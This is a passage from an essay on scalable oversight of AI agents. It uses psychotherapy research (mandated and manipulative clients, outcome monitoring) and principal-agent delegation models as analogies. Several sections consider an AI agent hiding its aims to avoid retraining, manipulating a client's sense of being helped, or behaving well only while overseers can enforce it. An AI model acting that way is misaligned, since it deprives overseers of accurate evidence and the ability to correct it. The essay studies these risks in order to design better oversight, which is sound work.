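| **What the human adds** | Outside view, questions, structure | Goals and reports of results | Feedback on the course of the work |
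| **Main source of information** | What the AI reports | The effect on the human's own life | The AI's reports, or recordings |
| **How the human can intervene** | Pause or end the session | Leave | Give feedback or escalate the case |
| **Main weakness** | The AI may misreport what it is doing | The human may not know what to ask for or when to leave | The AI may leave out its mistakes |

### The argument from analogy

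Someone who takes therapy as grounds for optimism about AI could argue as follows:

1. Therapists often help clients who are more capable than they are, and clients often benefit from therapists whose expertise they cannot judge.
2. Certain conditions make this possible, and none of them requires the less capable party to match the other's ability.
3. People can create the same conditions with a more capable AI.
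4. Therefore, people can usefully direct a more capable AI.

Research on psychotherapy can test the first premise. The second needs a list of conditions, and five seem important:

- Therapist and client want roughly the same result.
- Each tells the other things that the other could not easily find out.
- Someone can observe whether the client is getting better.
- Either of them can end the treatment.
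- The therapist has to meet standards that neither of them controls.

These conditions are one reply to the claim that an overseer must be nearly as capable as the agent. A client can judge her own recovery without understanding the treatment, just as the knee patient can judge the operation. Her disclosures also give the therapist, the more capable party, information that ability alone would not supply.

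The last condition helps less than it appears to, because licensing boards depend on experts to restrain other experts. The client doesn't need to understand therapy, but someone on the board does. So the second premise holds for the client and therapist, but not for the profession as a whole. If AI systems came to outperform every human expert, people would have to staff the equivalent of the licensing board with other AI systems, or rely on standards that non-experts could check.

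### Clients under court order

When a court orders an offender into therapy, the therapist and the patient may not share an aim. *What characterizes a good mental health professional in court-mandated treatment settings?* explains that the goals in such cases are to protect the public and prevent further offences. Others set these goals in advance, and the goals serve the patient only indirectly.

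This also makes disclosure dangerous. For *Court-Mandated Patients’ Perspectives on the Psychotherapist’s Dual Loyalty Conflict* (2021), Merkt, Wangmo and colleagues interviewed 41 people aged 50 to 76 receiving court-mandated treatment in Swiss institutions. Their therapists had to report their progress and risk of reoffending to the authorities, so an honest admission in therapy could count against release. To start participants talking about the conflict, the researchers asked them to place a coin inside a triangle representing their therapist's competing loyalties.

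Some participants trusted their therapists anyway. They attributed this to therapists respecting their pace, putting their health first, explaining the therapist's role clearly, and being open about what they would pass on. Hachtel, Vogel and Huber (2019), in *Mandated Treatment and Its Impact on Therapeutic Process and Outcome Factors*, similarly favour a "firm, but fair" style over harsh confrontation.

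Trust does not remove the conflict, however. *Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Family-Involved Treatment for Youth Problems* describes two studies of family therapy in which involuntary clients began with a weaker emotional bond to their therapists than voluntary clients. After four sessions the bond was similar in both groups, but they still differed in how much they agreed with their therapists on goals and tasks. A therapist who paid attention only to the emotional bond could have missed that remaining difference.

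Hachtel and colleagues report mixed results for mandated treatment. One analysis of 129 studies found it ineffective against reoffending in general, especially in custody, while voluntary treatment worked in any setting. They also argue that changes people make under outside pressure last only as long as the pressure does. An AI agent might likewise behave well only while its overseers could enforce it. If it had learned that admitting to certain aims led to retraining, it could have a reason to hide them, just as a prisoner has a reason to hide a violent fantasy.

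### Manipulative clients

A manipulative client corrupts the evidence the therapist relies on by lying about the past and performing well in sessions. Seto and Barbaree once reported that male sex offenders who scored high on psychopathy and also behaved better in treatment were almost four times as likely as the others to commit a new serious offence after release. This might suggest that the most dangerous men had learned to charm their therapists.

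*Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005) followed the same men for longer and used more complete police data. Psychopathy still predicted reoffending, but behaviour in treatment no longer did. This removes the evidence that good behaviour was a warning sign, but it doesn't show that good behaviour is reassuring.

The researchers could correct the earlier finding because the police database didn't depend on what the men told anyone. An overseer of a manipulative AI agent would need similarly independent evidence, such as activity logs that the agent could not edit. If the AI is the therapist, the human client is in a worse position, because the AI may have manipulated the client's own sense of having been helped.

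### Dependent clients

Clients who depend heavily on a therapist may become unable to use their right to leave. In *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care*, Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018) developed a questionnaire to measure such dependence and tested it on 742 outpatients. It covers submissiveness, need for contact, and a lack of perceived alternatives. The last of these bears most directly on ending therapy, because a client who believes nobody else can help is unlikely to use the right to go elsewhere.

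Dependence may also be hard to tell apart from a good relationship. *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program*, a study of a hospital programme for chronic depression, found that patients who reported depending on their therapists had worse outcomes. It suggests that personality disorders might explain the link, and notes other research connecting dependence with a better patient-therapist relationship. A satisfied user of an AI assistant might therefore be well served, dependent, or both.

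Ordinary therapy gives clients some protection against dependence, because they spend only an hour or two a week with the therapist and the rest of it with people who may offer other views. An AI assistant can be available all day. An organisation can become dependent in a more practical way, if it hands its accounts to an AI system and then lets the last person who understood them retire. It could still switch the system off, but it could no longer pay its staff on time. To keep switching off a practical option, it would have to pay for a working alternative during all the years when it seemed unnecessary.

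### Where the analogy breaks down

Most people in therapy want help, but AI agents do not ask for oversight. Ordinary therapy is meant to benefit the client, so the client is also the principal. When a human oversees an AI agent, the principals are other people. The overseer is therefore more like a prison therapist, who has to protect the public as well as help the patient. Developers may be able to train an agent to welcome correction, but the willingness would then come from training, whereas therapy clients usually arrive with it. A therapist's success with willing clients does not show how to produce that willingness.

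Therapists also share a human psychology with their clients. A therapist who has avoided a subject out of shame may guess that a client is doing the same. Therapists helped people long before anyone could observe a working brain, but they could use their own experience to make sense of what they heard. Their success might therefore offer less encouragement than it seems to overseers who can't see how an AI system reaches its decisions.

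Language models learn from human writing and can imitate many different characters, so their explanations of their behaviour can sound very human without describing what caused it. They also may not carry a lesson from one conversation into the next, as a client would. But an overseer, unlike a therapist, can run the same conversation a hundred times, change one sentence, and see what difference it makes.

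The difference in ability between therapist and client is also small. A brilliant client may reason better than her therapist, but she speaks at about the same speed, and he has a week to think between sessions. She cannot study thousands of his past conversations to predict which lie he will believe. An AI agent might be able to do that, and could take thousands of actions before its overseer next checked. When the therapist is the more capable party, he may know far more than his client, but he is usually not much better at general reasoning. So even excellent results from therapy would show only that a weaker party can direct a stronger one when the gap is about this small.

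Finally, therapists do not control what their clients do. The mathematician can go home and decide not to speak to anyone who attended her seminar. Her therapist can ask why, or eventually stop treating her. Therapy is therefore mainly evidence about influence, while directing an agent also includes correcting and stopping it. Overseers of AI often have more power than therapists, because they can retrain a system or remove its access to tools. They also need that power more, because an agent that ignores advice may harm people who never agreed to the arrangement.

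In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) think permanent control is the wrong aim for an AI that might deserve moral consideration. They also borrow from psychology, comparing alignment training to Freud's superego, the part of the mind that holds the rules a child absorbs from others. They want developers to reduce control gradually, as parents do, and eventually to negotiate with the AI. This would be closer to ordinary therapy, which succeeds when the client no longer needs the therapist. But developers would have to stop trying to keep the more capable party working for the less capable one.

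## What research on psychotherapy shows about helping without superior ability

The argument from therapy assumes that therapists often help clients who are more capable than they are. Researchers have hardly tested this directly. They have occasionally measured clients' intelligence, and have paid even less attention to therapists' intelligence. In *Prediction of Response to Medication and Cognitive Therapy* (2009), Fournier, DeRubeis and colleagues found that depressed patients with lower intelligence responded less well to both treatments. If anything, more intelligent clients seem easier to help, but the researchers did not test whether any patients were more intelligent than their therapists.

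Most of the relevant research examines therapists' knowledge and skill. On the whole, trained and experienced therapists don't get much better results than amateurs, although many of the studies are too small to rule out a modest advantage. This suggests that helping a client doesn't require expert knowledge.

### Amateurs and professionals

*Comparative Effectiveness of Paraprofessional and Professional Helpers* (1979), by Joseph Durlak, started a long argument. It reviewed 42 studies comparing professional therapists with paraprofessionals, who do similar work without the full professional training. Durlak concluded that the paraprofessionals' clients did at least as well as the professionals' clients, and sometimes better. Critics objected that many of the studies were poor. Berman and Norton left out the weakest ones in *Does Professional Training Make a Therapist More Effective?* (1985)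 and found the two groups about equally effective. Stein and Lambert, in *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome*, mention an extreme view from the 1960s that professionally trained therapists often do clients more harm than good.

A paraprofessional may be a social worker with years of practice at much the same job, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training very well. *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* (Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner test, Strupp and Hadley's Vanderbilt I study. College students with general interpersonal difficulties met twice a week, for three to four months, with either a highly experienced therapist or a college professor with no training in therapy. The researchers told the professors to help in whatever way they thought best. Both groups of students improved more than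 two control groups, and the professors' students did about as well as the therapists'. Burlingame and Barlow later got the same result with group therapy.

The researchers picked professors with a reputation for warmth and an interest in students, so we can learn little from the study about how well an average professor would do. The professors were presumably also at least as clever as the students. They lacked specialist knowledge, but this made no detectable difference for fairly mild problems.

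Polipo and colleagues warn that such studies were too small to detect modest differences. A trial needs almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. With 50 in each group, the true difference would have to be nearly three times as large for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

Trials of lay counsellors have been bigger. *The Healthy Activity Program* (Patel, Weobong and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in Goa, India, with 495 adults who had moderately severe to severe depression. After three months, 64% of those who saw a lay counsellor were in remission, compared with 39% of those who received only enhanced usual care. This shows that lay counsellors can help, but not that they match professionals. *Task-Sharing and Telemedicine Delivery of Psychotherapy to Treat Perinatal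 Depression* (Singla and colleagues, 2025) reports a North American trial that compared the two, with 1,230 participants. Non-specialists such as nurses and midwives did no worse than specialists, within a margin the researchers had set beforehand.

Smaller comparisons mostly give similar results, with some exceptions. *Associations between therapist factors and treatment efficacy in randomized controlled trials*, a meta-analysis of trauma therapy for young people, found a clear advantage for professionals over lay therapists in only one type of comparison, where the data on lay therapists came from a single study. *Quality improvement, implementation, and dissemination strategies to improve mental health care* describes a comparison of school counsellors and psychologists in which most outcomes were similar, but the counsellors' clients did worse on three, including remission. In *Assessing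 the Short-Term Efficacy of Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia*, people using an online programme benefited about as much from a research assistant's phone calls as from a therapist's. However, they completed far fewer of the assistant's calls, so they may have valued the therapist more than their symptom scores suggest.

Lay counsellors still depend on expertise, because they usually follow a treatment that specialists designed and trained them to deliver. An overseer who knows little about a subject might similarly do well with a good procedure, but someone who knows more has to write it and foresee the sort of problem that comes up.

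Experience does not seem to help much either. *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* notes that recent comparisons have generally not found that experienced therapists get better results than trainees. It also followed 170 therapists, some of them for many years, and found that their results got very slightly worse over time. One possible reason is that therapists rarely find out how their former clients are doing. A surgeon sees at once when a patient is bleeding, but a therapist may not know whether a client who stopped coming recovered or gave up.

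### Why some therapists do better than others

Some therapists are more effective than others, even if clients can't tell much from their qualifications. *Identifying Highly Effective Psychotherapists in a Managed Care Environment* (2005) used treatment records from 10,812 patients to identify the most effective quarter of therapists in one period and check their results in the next. Their new patients improved on average 53.3% more than other therapists' patients. Neither the mix of patients nor the therapists' training and experience explained the difference.

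Interpersonal skill is the best candidate so far for what makes some therapists more effective than others. Anderson, Ogles and colleagues showed therapists videos of difficult moments with clients, such as a client turning hostile, and scored their responses on eight skills, including empathy, persuasiveness, verbal fluency and the ability to repair a damaged relationship. According to Polipo and colleagues, therapists who score higher on these skills get better results.

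In a later experiment, Anderson's team tried to separate the effects of interpersonal skill and clinical training. They selected 23 doctoral students with either high or low interpersonal skill. Eleven were training in clinical psychology, and the rest were in fields like biology and had no clinical training. Each saw clients for seven weekly sessions. Skill predicted how much the clients improved, but training did not. Highly skilled students from other fields apparently helped clients more than clinical students with low skill did. The clinical students had completed only two years of their course, so the experiment did not test the effect of full training.

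Therapy is an awkward example of the weak helping the strong, because the capability gap depends on the task, and the task in therapy is largely interpersonal. A therapist who cannot follow a mathematician's proofs may be much better than she is at noticing that she changes the subject whenever her father comes up. He may well be the more capable of the two in the abilities that therapy requires. So the research supports the claim that a helper can do without specialist training, and probably without superior general intelligence, but not the claim that a helper needs no advantage at all.

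### The therapeutic alliance

Much of what skilled therapists do is reflected in the *therapeutic alliance*, the bond between therapist and client and their agreement on goals and tasks. The largest meta-analysis, *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (2018) by Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients. It found a correlation of about 0.28 between the alliance and the outcome, so differences in the alliance are associated with about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in how well clients do. The correlation is modest but very consistent across different kinds of therapy.

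It is much less certain that a good alliance causes clients to improve. Clients who start to feel better may like their therapist more for it. *Presidential address* (2007), Michael Lambert's summary of a decade's research on monitoring clients, estimates that perhaps a quarter of patients improve dramatically early on. If researchers measure the alliance at the third or fourth session, some of those patients will already be crediting their therapist. Some clients may also be both easier to get along with and easier to treat.

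Researchers can't randomly give some clients a good relationship, or alliance, with their therapist, so they have tried to tell from timing whether a better alliance reduces symptoms or results from their easing. In *The Reciprocal Relationship Between Alliance and Early Treatment Symptoms* (2020), Flückiger and colleagues tracked session-to-session changes in data from 17 studies. A better alliance tended to precede lower symptoms at the next session, and lower symptoms tended to precede a better alliance, so both explanations seem partly right.

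*Untangling the Alliance-Outcome Correlation* (Baldwin, Wampold and Imel, 2007) compared 80 therapists using data from 331 of their clients. Therapists who formed better alliances on average also got better results on average, but among clients of the same therapist, those with a better alliance did not do noticeably better. This counts against the idea that the whole correlation comes from agreeable clients. It also contradicts what many therapists believe. The psychologist Daryl Chow said in Clearer Thinking's *There are shrinks, and then there are SUPER-shrinks* (2024) that most therapists he asks attribute a good alliance to the fit between two people.

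Agreement on goals is the part most relevant to the analogy with AI. It suggests, as one would expect, that helping goes better when both parties are trying to do the same thing, but the research can't show how much better.

### Therapists rarely foresee deterioration

Between 5% and 10% of clients get worse during therapy. A therapist who notices this early can change the treatment, so spotting these clients is a good test of how well a helper judges work they are closely involved in.

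Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005), in *A Lab Test and Algorithms for Identifying Clients at Risk*, ran this test with 40 therapists, half trainees and half experienced. Lambert reports that clients regularly filled in the Outcome Questionnaire-45, 45 questions about symptoms, relationships and daily life. A higher score is worse, and a change of 14 points is too large to attribute to chance. For three weeks, the therapists said after every session whether they expected the client to leave therapy worse off than at the start. They knew the questionnaire and the threshold for deterioration, and the researchers had told them that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate.

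Eight percent of the 550 clients would have been 44 people, but the therapists predicted that only three would get worse. One of those three did, as did 39 others.

These therapists were right about 509 of the 550 clients, or 93%. Someone who predicted that nobody would get worse, without meeting any of the clients, would have been right about 510. When failures are rare, an overseer can have a high accuracy rate and still be useless at finding them.

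The therapists correctly noted that 16 clients were in a worse state at a particular session than when they began treatment, but didn't take this as a sign of how the treatment would end. Perhaps they thought that clients often get worse before they get better, a reassuring belief because a bad week can't count as evidence against it.

Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, examined therapists' notes from ordinary practice at a university counselling centre. In 70 sessions, a client's score was at least 14 points worse than at the first session, but the therapist's notes recorded any worsening in only 21% of them. Larger declines should have been easier to spot, yet when the score had worsened by 30 points or more between consecutive sessions, the notes mentioned it in only 13 of 41 cases (32%). Some therapists may have noticed and not written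 it down. But the clients' scores were often in their files, so having the data available was evidently not enough.

Therapists also think highly of their own work. In *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012) asked 129 therapists in private practice to compare themselves with peers who had similar credentials. On average, they placed themselves at the 80th percentile. A quarter placed themselves at the 90th or above, and none placed themselves below the 50th. They thought that 77% of their clients improved, whereas a large study of routine care had found that about a third did. Nearly half said that none of their clients got worse.

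Only 26% of the therapists who received the survey returned it, and the better ones may have been more likely to reply. Nobody checked how their clients were doing. But such overconfidence isn't limited to therapists. In an older study at General Electric, engineers placed themselves on average at the 78th percentile, and only two out of 92 thought they were in the bottom half.

An experiment that Chow described to Clearer Thinking hints that therapists can become more skilled without becoming more confident. Therapists practised responding to difficult conversations, and some received feedback on their answers while the others reflected on their own. Only the therapists who received feedback improved, and they doubted themselves more as they went along.

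### What clients hide

A therapist's judgement also suffers because clients leave things out. Blanchard and Farber (2016), in *Lying in Psychotherapy*, surveyed 547 current and former therapy clients, and 93% remembered lying to their therapist. Some lies were polite, such as pretending to find a suggestion helpful. Others concerned what the therapist most needed to know. More than half of respondents had played down how bad they felt, and almost a third had hidden or lied about thoughts of suicide.

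In later work, Blanchard and Farber asked clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts. Their most common worry was what the therapist would do with the information, especially that they might be hospitalized against their will. Most had chosen therapy and wanted it to work, but like the trainees who kept mistakes from their supervisors, they still had something to lose by being honest.

Surveys like this depend on people reporting their own dishonesty truthfully, and a person who answers "never" may have forgotten. They also count a single white lie the same as years of deception. They are better evidence that concealment is common than of how much harm it does.

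### Measuring progress

*Outcome monitoring* is the obvious remedy for poor judgement. A client regularly fills in a questionnaire, and the therapist sees the results in time to act on them. Lambert and his colleagues at Brigham Young University built one of the most widely studied systems around the Outcome Questionnaire-45.

To estimate normal progress, they sorted 11,492 earlier patients into 50 groups by starting score. The software compares each new client with the group that had similar starting scores. If the client is progressing roughly as expected, the therapist gets a green message. Clients among the worst 15% for their group trigger a yellow warning, and those among the worst 10% trigger a red one, meaning the therapist should consider a different approach. The system has no information about the client's childhood or the therapist's methods. Lambert reports that adding the diagnosis,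 age or type of therapy to the starting score and early response to treatment barely improves the predictions.

Hannan's therapists identified one of the 40 clients who deteriorated, while the system flagged 77% of them over the same three weeks. Hannan and colleagues report that it had flagged 85% by the third session and all of them by the end of treatment. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the therapists, because the researchers used the same questionnaire to predict deterioration and to define it. Lambert acknowledges this and says it would be better to judge the final outcome by several independent measures.

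The system also produces a great many false alarms. In Lambert's studies, it typically flags about 88% of the clients who go on to get worse, but only about 20% of its warnings turn out to be right. For 1,000 clients, of whom 80 get worse, the numbers look roughly like this:

| | Client gets worse | Client does not get worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 70 | 280 |
| **No warning** | 10 | 640 |

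Four out of five warnings are wrong, but this is tolerable because a warning usually leads only to a conversation, not to a drastic change of treatment. The therapist can concentrate on 350 clients instead of 1,000 and be fairly relaxed about the other 650, of whom about ten will get worse.

In the first five controlled trials, the warnings seemed to make a large difference to the clients who set them off. Without feedback, 20% of those clients left therapy worse off than when they started. That share fell to 15% when their therapists saw the warnings, and to 12% when the clients received feedback too. It fell to 8% when therapists also had support tools, which included further questionnaires and a guide to working out what was going wrong. Feedback made little difference to outcomes for clients who were doing fine.

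Later research has found smaller benefits. De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration*, combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Therapy with feedback reduced symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations more than therapy without it. That is about three points on Lambert's questionnaire, where one client's score must change by 14 points to count as a reliable change. The average client with feedback therefore ended up better off than about 56% of those without it. Fewer clients dropped out with feedback (20.9%) than without it (24.5%). Slightly fewer deteriorated (4.6% against 5.4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

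For clients who were not progressing well, the type of feedback mattered a good deal:

- Raw scores alone had almost no effect (0.04 standard deviations).
- Comparing scores with an expected course of recovery did slightly better (0.12).
- Adding support tools did best (0.36).

So telling a therapist that something is wrong seems much less useful than also helping them find out what. Even these modest benefits may be overstated. The overall effect was 0.19 when researchers measured the outcome with the same questionnaire they used for feedback, but only 0.08 when they used a different one. Clients who see the same questions every week, and know that their therapist will look at the answers, may learn to give encouraging ones.

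Other meta-analyses give similar figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems in Treatment* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues) found an overall effect of 0.14, and 0.29 for clients who were off track. The most recent, *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* (Machleid, Michnevich and colleagues, 2026), covers only remote monitoring, mostly by phone, of people with a diagnosed mental disorder. Its nine randomised trials generally showed small benefits, and it describes the evidence as still limited.

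Although therapists' unaided judgement is very bad, feedback helps only a little, partly because many therapists ignore it. In an earlier trial that de Jong and colleagues cite, only half of the therapists actively used the reports, and only their clients benefited. The Center for Psychotherapy Research's *How measuring progress during therapy changes the work of therapists* (2025), which summarises 47 qualitative studies, also concludes that the benefits depend on how carefully therapists work the measurements into their sessions.

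Warnings may also discourage someone who doesn't know how to respond. De Jong, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*, describe research suggesting that warnings alone can demoralise therapists. They also describe studies in which feedback did not help patients with very severe problems or may even have harmed them. In one trial, therapists who got warnings and support tools had become less optimistic by the tenth session, while their clients did better. Therapists who got feedback without warnings stayed as optimistic as those who got no feedback.

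### From clients to AI agents

A manager who supervises an AI agent could easily end up like Hannan's therapists. The manager sees each piece of work as it comes in, forms an impression that things are going well, and never compares this month with last month. If the agent writes software, a fairly simple remedy could be to track how many of its changes other people later have to undo, and to decide in advance what number should trigger a closer look. The manager wouldn't have to understand the code, just as Lambert's software works without any understanding of the client. But research on support tools suggests the manager would also need a plan for what to do when the count reaches that number, and probably somebody to call who does understand the code.

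Setting the threshold would be harder for AI models than in a clinic. Lambert's team had thousands of earlier patients to learn from, and depressed people in 2007 were presumably much like those in 2001. But companies replace AI models every few months, and a failure rate that was normal for the last model may be alarming in the next one.

The bigger difference is that most clients in these studies wanted to get better and had little reason to fake a recovery for months, so it made sense to give them the questionnaire. With an AI agent, the questionnaire should go to the people the agent works for.

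## Compatible aims: how an uninformed principal can use an informed agent

Research on the therapeutic alliance doesn't establish how close two parties' aims must be for one to help the other. Economists have studied this question with mathematical models of a principal who relies on a better-informed agent, and a simple enough model gives a numerical answer. Most of the models are about employees, managers and politicians. *Governing AI Agents* applies them to AI, together with the law of agency. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that they are also the best way to study AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. In these models, the principal usually also oversees the agent.

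### Hidden action and hidden information

An agent can be hard to direct because the principal can't see what the agent does (*hidden action*) or doesn't know what the agent knows (*hidden information*). Neither problem would matter much if the principal and agent had exactly the same aims.

As an example of hidden action, suppose a shop owner hires a salesman to sell a piano. The salesman has an 80% chance of selling it if he tries hard, which he would do for $100, and a 40% chance if he doesn't try. An owner who could watch him would pay $100 for the effort. An owner who can't watch him has to pay for a sale instead, and the bonus must be at least $250. At $250, he gains $100 on average whether he tries (0.8 × $250 − $100) or not (0.4 × $250). With any smaller bonus, he would do better not to try.

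The owner therefore pays $200 on average for $100 worth of effort. Economists call the extra $100 an *agency rent*. It depends on the salesman having no money of his own. If he could pay $100 up front for the job, the owner would get the rent back.

Paying for results is less useful when the principal doesn't know which results are good. Economists who study *delegation* usually leave out pay and ask which decisions the principal should let the agent make. This approach suits AI agents fairly well, since they don't work for wages.

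### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. A board of directors can reject the chief executive's plans but often approves them without much scrutiny, because the chief executive knows the business better and the directors might choose a worse plan themselves.

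In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects, some of them very bad. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite. This is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests coincide, and she accepts it. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Before subtracting the cost of finding out, she can expect:

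*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Suppose her favourite project is worth 100, *α* is 0.6, and she is informed 20% of the time and he 70%. She gets 20 from her own choices and 0.8 × 0.7 × 60 = 33.6 from his, or 53.6 in total. She has all the formal authority, but he effectively makes 56% of the decisions and she makes 20%. If she ignored his recommendations whenever she couldn't check them, she would get only 20. A principal can therefore do well even when she directs an agent largely in name.

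This works only because the agent's favourite project is good for her on average, which is an assumption of the model. If it lost her 40 instead, accepting his recommendations would leave her with 20 − 22.4 = −2.4, and she would be better off without him.

Supervising the agent more closely also gives him less reason to do research. If the principal raises her own chance of being informed from 20% to 60%, she halves the chance that his research will affect the decision. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best organisations always leave their bosses overloaded. An AI agent might not need this incentive if its developers had trained it to investigate thoroughly whether or not anyone would overrule it.

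### The town and its engineer

A second model allows an exact comparison between asking an expert for advice and letting the expert decide. Suppose a town council needs to build a flood wall. The council knows only that the right amount to spend, *x*, is between 0 and 1 million euros, with every amount equally likely. The engineer has surveyed the river and knows *x*, but she likes sturdy walls and would prefer to spend *x* + *b*, where *b* is 0.1 million euros (€100,000).

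If the town spends *y*, the council's loss is (*y* − *x*)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The engineer's loss is (*y* − *x* − *b*)². The aim gap is *b*, and the only capability gap is that she knows *x* and the council does not.

If the council ignores her, it should spend 0.5, the average. Its error is then equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. Guessing the middle of a range of width *w* gives an average squared error of *w*²/12, so the council's expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

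If the council asked her for the right figure and believed her answer, she would overstate it by 0.1. If it subtracted 0.1 from whatever she said, she would add more, so the council can't rely on precise advice from her. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that vague advice can still be credible. The expert truthfully reports only which of several ranges the answer falls in.

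The engineer can use two ranges, "small" and "large". Call the dividing point *s*. When she says "small", the council spends the middle of the lower range, *s*/2. When she says "large", it spends (1 + *s*)/2. If *x* is exactly *s*, she must be indifferent between the two, or she would lie about cases near the line. Her ideal amount, *s* + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between them:

*s* + 0.1 = *s*/2 + 0.25, so *s* = 0.3

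The council spends 0.15 or 0.65, and its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.031.

She can't usefully add a third range. In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives the rule that each range is longer than the last by four times the bias, here 0.4. Even if the first had almost no length, three ranges would need 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and only 1 is available. Dean also notes that the model allows "babbling", where the expert talks at random and the council ignores her. So 0.031 is the best the council can get from advice, and it might do worse.

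Now suppose the council lets the engineer decide. She always spends 0.1 too much, so the loss is 0.1² = 0.010, about a third of the loss with the best advice. The council accepts a small, constant error and gets the full benefit of her survey. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) finds more generally that a principal should hand over the decision rather than ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off.

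The council can do slightly better by letting the engineer spend whatever she likes up to 0.9. When *x* is below 0.8, she spends *x* + 0.1, as before. When it is higher, she wants more than 0.9 and has to settle for 0.9, which is the middle of the range from 0.8 to 1. The expected loss is:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2²/12 = 0.0087

No other cap does better than 0.9. The cap matters only when the engineer reaches it, which happens when *x* is above 0.8, and 0.9 is what the council would choose if that were all it knew. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits the economist Bengt Holmström with proving in 1977 that no more elaborate restriction would do better in this setting.

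The typical error, measured as the square root of the expected loss, falls from about €289,000 when the council guesses to €176,000 with advice, €100,000 with full delegation and €93,000 with the cap. Most of the improvement comes from using the engineer's advice instead of guessing.

### How far apart the aims can be

The cap becomes more important as the engineer's bias grows. The best cap is 1 − *b*, and the expected losses are as follows:

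| Aim gap (*b*) | No advice | Best advice | Full delegation | Delegation with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Advice becomes worthless when the bias reaches 0.25, and full delegation becomes worse than guessing at about 0.29. Delegating with a spending cap remains useful until the bias reaches 0.5. At that point the cap is also 0.5 and the engineer always spends exactly that much, so the council does no better than it would by deciding without her.

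The council's ignorance matters as much as the engineer's bias. Suppose the right amount could be anything up to 2 million euros, and the bias is still 0.1. The best cap is now 1.9 million. The loss from guessing quadruples to 0.333, but the loss from delegating with that cap barely rises, from 0.0087 to 0.0093. So when the principal's and agent's aims differ only slightly, the case for giving the agent discretion within limits gets stronger the more the agent knows that the principal doesn't. The argument against weak overseers would suggest nearly the opposite. This result depends, however, on the bias staying the same as the agent's advantage grows.

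Laussel and Long (2019) find something similar in a model of voters and politicians, where greater uncertainty about the state of the world widens the range of policies that voters should let a politician choose from. But *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) shows that more private information can lead to more or less delegation, depending on which situations are likely. If small projects are much more likely to be right than large ones, the principal may do best to ignore the agent completely.

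The council might not know how biased the engineer is. Suppose her bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. The average, 0.2, would call for a cap of 0.8, but the best single cap is 0.75, because large biases do disproportionate damage. If her bias turns out to be 0.05, the council's expected loss is 0.0070, three times what it would be if the council had known. A principal who might be dealing with a badly misaligned agent therefore has to make less use of a well-aligned agent's abilities.

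The council could try to sort engineers by offering them a choice of terms. But Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that one cap for everyone is best if the principal dislikes large errors strongly enough.

The engineer might also have to do a survey to learn *x*. If she skips it, she will spend 0.6, the average plus her bias. Ball and Gao show that the council may want to forbid amounts close to 0.6, so that skipping the survey leaves her with an uncomfortable choice. They also find that, under some conditions, a slightly biased agent is better than an unbiased one. An unbiased engineer who skipped the survey would choose 0.5, which is also the council's best guess, so forbidding that amount would hurt both of them.

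### Keeping to the limits

The cap works only if the council lets the engineer choose how much to spend below it. When she spends 0.6, the council can work out that the right amount was 0.5, and it will be tempted to cut her budget. If she expects this, she will inflate her figures, and the result will again be vague advice and a loss of at least 0.031. Alonso and Matouschek show that a principal who deals with many agents over time, and cares enough about the future, can resist the temptation because overruling one agent would make later ones less forthcoming.

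Therapy clients face a similar problem when they hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what the therapist will do. The overseer of an AI agent can retrain it at any time, so the overseer may find it hard to promise not to act on what the agent reveals. An agent indifferent to being corrected would have no reason to hold anything back, but whether people can build one is a separate question.

The engineer must also be unable to exceed the cap. A town can easily arrange this, since the treasurer can refuse to pay any invoice over €900,000. The models assume it. They also assume that the council knows the range of possible costs and whether the engineer would prefer to spend more or less than it would, and that the budget is the only thing she can affect.

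This result depends heavily on the last assumption. Compared with guessing, capped delegation reduces the council's average loss by about 0.075 per decision. Suppose the engineer can also do something that the council hasn't thought of and no spending limit covers, and that it would cause the town a loss of 100. Delegation is then worthwhile only if the chance of her doing it in any one decision is less than about 1 in 1,300. The council can't use the model to estimate that chance.

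### Hanson's case against an agency apocalypse

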